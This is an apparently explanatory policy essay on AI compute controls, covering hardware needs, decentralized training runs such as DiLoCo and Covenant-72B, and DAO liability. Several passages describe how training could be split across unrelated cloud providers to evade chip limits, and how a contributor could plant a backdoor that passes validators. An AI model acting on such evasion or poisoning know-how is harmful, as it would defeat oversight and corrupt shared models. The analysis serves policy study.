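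The largest models are harder to modify because they need more memory. Common training methods use about 16 bytes of memory for each weight they change, so adjusting all 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would take about 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 chips with 80 gigabytes each. People modifying a model can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small adapter beside them. Anyone with enough hardware to run the model then needs only a little more to fine-tune it.

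How much hardware it takes to run a model depends mainly on the model's size. At four bits per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. That fills at least eighteen 80-gigabyte chips, before counting the memory the model needs to process a conversation. At $2 an hour for each chip, a user could rent them for $36 an hour. The 750 chips allowed under the November rule could hold 41 copies.

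A model with eight billion parameters needs only about four gigabytes of memory at the same precision, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. Its developer may have distilled it from a much larger model. No chip rule now in force or before Congress would stop someone from running it.

Limits on hardware matter more for large-scale misuse than for a single attack. A government that wanted to run a million AI agents at once would need an enormous number of chips, and export rules could reduce how many it had. A criminal who wants to run one copy of a good model for a weekend needs only as much hardware as many small businesses can rent.

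Fixed limits also become less effective as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen months. If that continued for two years, developers could do with 750 chips what takes 6,000 today. The November limit is set in computing power rather than number of chips, so it accounts for faster chips but not for better algorithms.

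Officials could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to check many more customers, most of them doing nothing dangerous. Defenders of fixed limits can reply that the richest developers benefit from the same improvements and will usually reach new capabilities first, where regulators can see them. Seeing a capability early helps governments prepare for it, as the lag between closed and open models does, but it doesn't stop the capability from spreading later.

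### Training one model on many owners' machines

Compute controls are based on the assumption that a large training run takes place in one data centre, or in a few with the same owner. Decentralized training is an attempt to train large models without concentrating the work in this way.

In ordinary training, many chips hold copies of the model and work on different examples. After every step, each chip shares its proposed changes to the weights, and every copy applies the average. For a model with 10 billion parameters, a full set of changes takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Fast cables inside a data centre can move that almost at once. Sending it over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take nearly 27 minutes, and a long training run has tens of thousands of steps or more.

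The most important solution is to share less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had each group of chips train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before contacting the others. Each group then sent only the total change in its weights. The system averaged these changes, used the average to update the shared model, and sent the new version to every group for the next round. With eight groups and 500 steps between exchanges, the model performed about as well as one trained with constant communication.

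Contributors can also compress what they send. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained its INTELLECT-1 model with 100 local steps per round and used 8 bits for each change instead of 32. Sending updates 100 times less often and making each one a quarter of the size reduced communication about 400-fold.

Contributors to Covenant-72B, a larger model from 2026, compressed their updates much further. Each sent only the largest changes, about one in 64, using two bits for each value and twelve for its position. For 72 billion parameters, this reduces an update from 288 gigabytes to about two, which a connection of 100 megabits a second can send in under three minutes. Contributors kept a record of the changes they left out and added them to later rounds.

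An open network must also detect contributors who cheat. Someone might copy another person's update, submit random numbers to collect a reward, or try to damage the model. In the Covenant run, validators tested whether an update made the model better at predicting text, and whether it helped more with the text assigned to that contributor than with other text. If it didn't help more with the assigned text, that suggested the contributor hadn't done the work.

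These tests are better at detecting contributors who skip the work than those who sabotage the model. A contributor who trained honestly on the assigned text and also added a hidden backdoor could improve the average prediction and pass. Anthropic and AISI found that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, which suggests that the harmful part could be very small, although their experiment involved poisoned data in ordinary training.

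### How large pooled runs have become

The runs below show how the method has grown. The FLOP figures for the two pretraining runs come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Computation | Contributors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP, on 1 trillion tokens | 30 approved providers, up to 14 machines at a time |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on an existing Qwen model, so no comparable total | Open to outside contributors, who generated practice answers |
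| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | 106 billion, of which 12 billion are active | At most about 10^24 FLOP, added to an existing Z.ai model | One company, using one cluster of 512 H200 chips |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, on 1.1 trillion tokens | About 70 over the whole run, around 20 at a time, open to anyone |

INTELLECT-2 divided the work differently from the pretraining runs. Outside contributors used the current model to attempt problems, and Prime Intellect's trusted machines updated the weights from the results. This suits decentralized work because contributors can generate answers for a long time without communicating with each other. A contributor might cheat by using a smaller model, so the company checked a compact fingerprint of the calculations behind each answer.

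Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster of 512 rented chips to train INTELLECT-3. One company's choice is weak evidence, but it suggests that decentralized training was still less convenient than renting chips in one place, even for a developer that specialised in it.

Covenant-72B's developers described it in March 2026 as the largest pretraining run of its kind. On standard tests it performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Its training used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the level at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose, but about 21 times below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading closed model that xAI released in 2025, took about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

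That gap could narrow quickly. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in decentralized training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest runs of any kind. If both rates continued, a thousandfold gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI considered further growth technically feasible, but the early experiments were so small that a few serious projects could produce a very high growth rate.

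Performing 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s at the speed used above, if the pooled run wastes no time. A well-funded network might gather that many. Performing 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes about 29,000, and owners of that many advanced chips can usually make money from them in easier ways.

Memory requirements also limit who can take part. In the Covenant run, each contributor had to hold a full copy of the model and typically used a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. People can't join such a run with the graphics card in a gaming computer. Many contributors would have to rent machines from cloud companies, which governments can regulate.

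But each rental would look harmless, because a machine with eight chips is a tiny fraction of the November limit and the cloud company would see one small customer among many. Tang and Tran report that if someone could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, officials might have to set their limits ten times lower to detect it.

A large company could use the same techniques without involving strangers. Google had trained its first Gemini models across several data centres by 2023. A Chinese developer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and synchronise them every few hundred steps. The November rule counts the combined computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and workloads as a whole. But if only the customer links them, each operator may not know that the others are involved. The rule depends on what the supplier or operator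 knows, so it may apply to this arrangement only if somebody compares customer lists.

For the next few years, the more important use of decentralized training is probably by companies that spread out their own runs to avoid compute limits. Such a company has the money to reach the frontier and a strong reason to avoid the limits, but a government that discovers the scheme still knows whom to penalise.

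### Who answers for a pooled run

A permissionless run lets anyone contribute computing power, but someone still has to choose the architecture, the data and the training plan. Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-1, and the group that designed and launched the Covenant-72B run did it for that model. A regulator who wanted dangerous biology filtered out of Covenant-72B's training data could have asked the people who selected the data, without finding anyone who contributed computing power.

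EU law leads to a similar result, since the European Commission normally treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider. American state laws are harder to apply. If a hundred contributors each supplied 10^24 FLOP to a training run, the total of 10^26 would reach California's threshold, but each contributor would have supplied only a hundredth of that amount. The state could pursue whoever initiated the training, or argue that the contributors formed a single association.

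It is harder to apply the law to a network whose founders have left and whose members vote on the data, the budget and the release. No leading model has come from such a group, but courts have dealt with similar groups in finance, called decentralized autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members of a DAO use digital tokens to vote on how to run shared software. In two American cases, courts considered whether the law can hold a DAO itself responsible.

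In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the federal regulator of derivatives markets sued a DAO for operating an unlawful trading platform. The founders had transferred the platform to the DAO, hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. A federal trial court in California let the regulator deliver the lawsuit through the platform's online help chat and a discussion forum. The court also accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued even if it was never registered. The DAO never responded, so the court entered a default judgment ordering it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

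The judgment was against the DAO, not its individual members. In an earlier settlement with the founders, the regulator had argued that people who vote their tokens are personally liable for what the group does. One of the regulator's commissioners disagreed, and the court didn't have to decide the question.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) came closer to that question. An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and several of its large investors. Another judge in the same district found it plausible that Lido was a general partnership under California law, which would make its partners personally liable for its debts even if they never meant to form one. The judge allowed the claims against three investment firms that had allegedly taken part in running Lido, but dismissed the claim against a fourth because the plaintiff had alleged little more than that the firm had invested.

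The Lido decision suggests that, in a training network, voting on the data or the release carries more legal risk than just holding a token. It is much less informative about someone who only contributes chips. Partners normally share the profits of a business they own together, and under California law a payment for services doesn't make someone a partner. A contributor who earns tokens for each accepted update may look more like a supplier than an owner. Volunteers who train a free model might not be running a business for profit.

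Neither ruling settles who would pay a person injured by a model. Ooki didn't defend itself, and the Lido judge decided only that the case could continue, without finding anyone liable. Both cases concerned financial rules, not whether a contributor's carelessness had helped a stranger commit a crime. Groups can also protect their members by registering. Wyoming, for example, lets a DAO organise as a limited liability company or a nonprofit association.

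If courts did treat every contributor as a partner, the rich and identifiable ones would probably pay the damages. An investment fund with a few votes could owe money for a decision that anonymous token holders made. This would discourage respectable investors and universities from joining, which could shrink a network that depends on expensive hardware. It would do little to deter members who hide their names.

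A court order also has limited effect on a network that can continue without a particular website or company. Authorities might have more effect by acting against the organiser before the run ends, or against the exchanges where contributors sell their tokens for money. Seizing the weights before publication would be difficult, because in a pooled run every contributor already has a copy.

### Privacy, concentrated power and unmonitored hardware

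A cloud company would have to look beyond the size of each rental to catch someone who splits a job into small pieces. Tang and Tran say it might compare payment details, login times and patterns of use across many accounts. Most of the customers it monitored would be researchers, startups and ordinary businesses. Clearer rules on what companies collect, how long they keep it and who can see it would reduce the harm, but companies would still have to monitor many innocent customers to find a few hidden training runs.

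Supporters reply that frontier training uses far more computing power than ordinary work, so a high limit affects few people. This is a fair answer for training at a single site, but it is weaker for pooled training, because a limit low enough to cover a contributor with eight chips would also cover many university laboratories.

Compute controls also give more power to those who already have it. Nvidia's location software sends its data to Nvidia, which has also agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia could soon know a good deal about where AI chips operate and which open models people download. American officials can decide whether a business in Malaysia gets the hardware it needs, while a competitor with an American parent is exempt from the new destination licence. An executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

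A handful of companies would dominate advanced chips even without government controls, so the controls are only partly responsible for the concentration. Safeguards can also limit what the controller learns or does. The program that Nvidia installs on servers is open source, so customers can inspect what it collects, and Nvidia has told customers that its location software can't switch chips off remotely. An independent body could receive the location data instead of the manufacturer. But one of the main reasons people work on decentralized training is to escape dependence on a few companies, and stricter controls would give them another reason.

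Restrictions can also push users towards hardware that nobody monitors. Tang and Tran note that tighter checks on cloud customers could increase demand for smuggled chips, and that Beijing has reportedly allowed some imports only if the buyers also bought Chinese chips. NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the American controls began. The increase fits the wider evidence that trade moved to China's neighbours, though a billing address doesn't show where a chip ended up.

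Controls that push developers onto other hardware can still delay them. Tang and Tran say that Chinese chips generally work together less well in large clusters than the H200 and have less mature software. A developer that switches to them may need more time and electricity to train the same model. If the aim is to delay the next generation of open models by a year, controls can succeed even though everyone eventually finds other hardware.

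The effect of that delay also depends on who releases the best open models. Most come from Chinese companies, so American chip controls slow the developers whose weights the rest of the world downloads. Without new Chinese models, American or European open models might replace them, possibly with better safeguards. Or users might keep the models they already have, which still run on any machine that can hold them.
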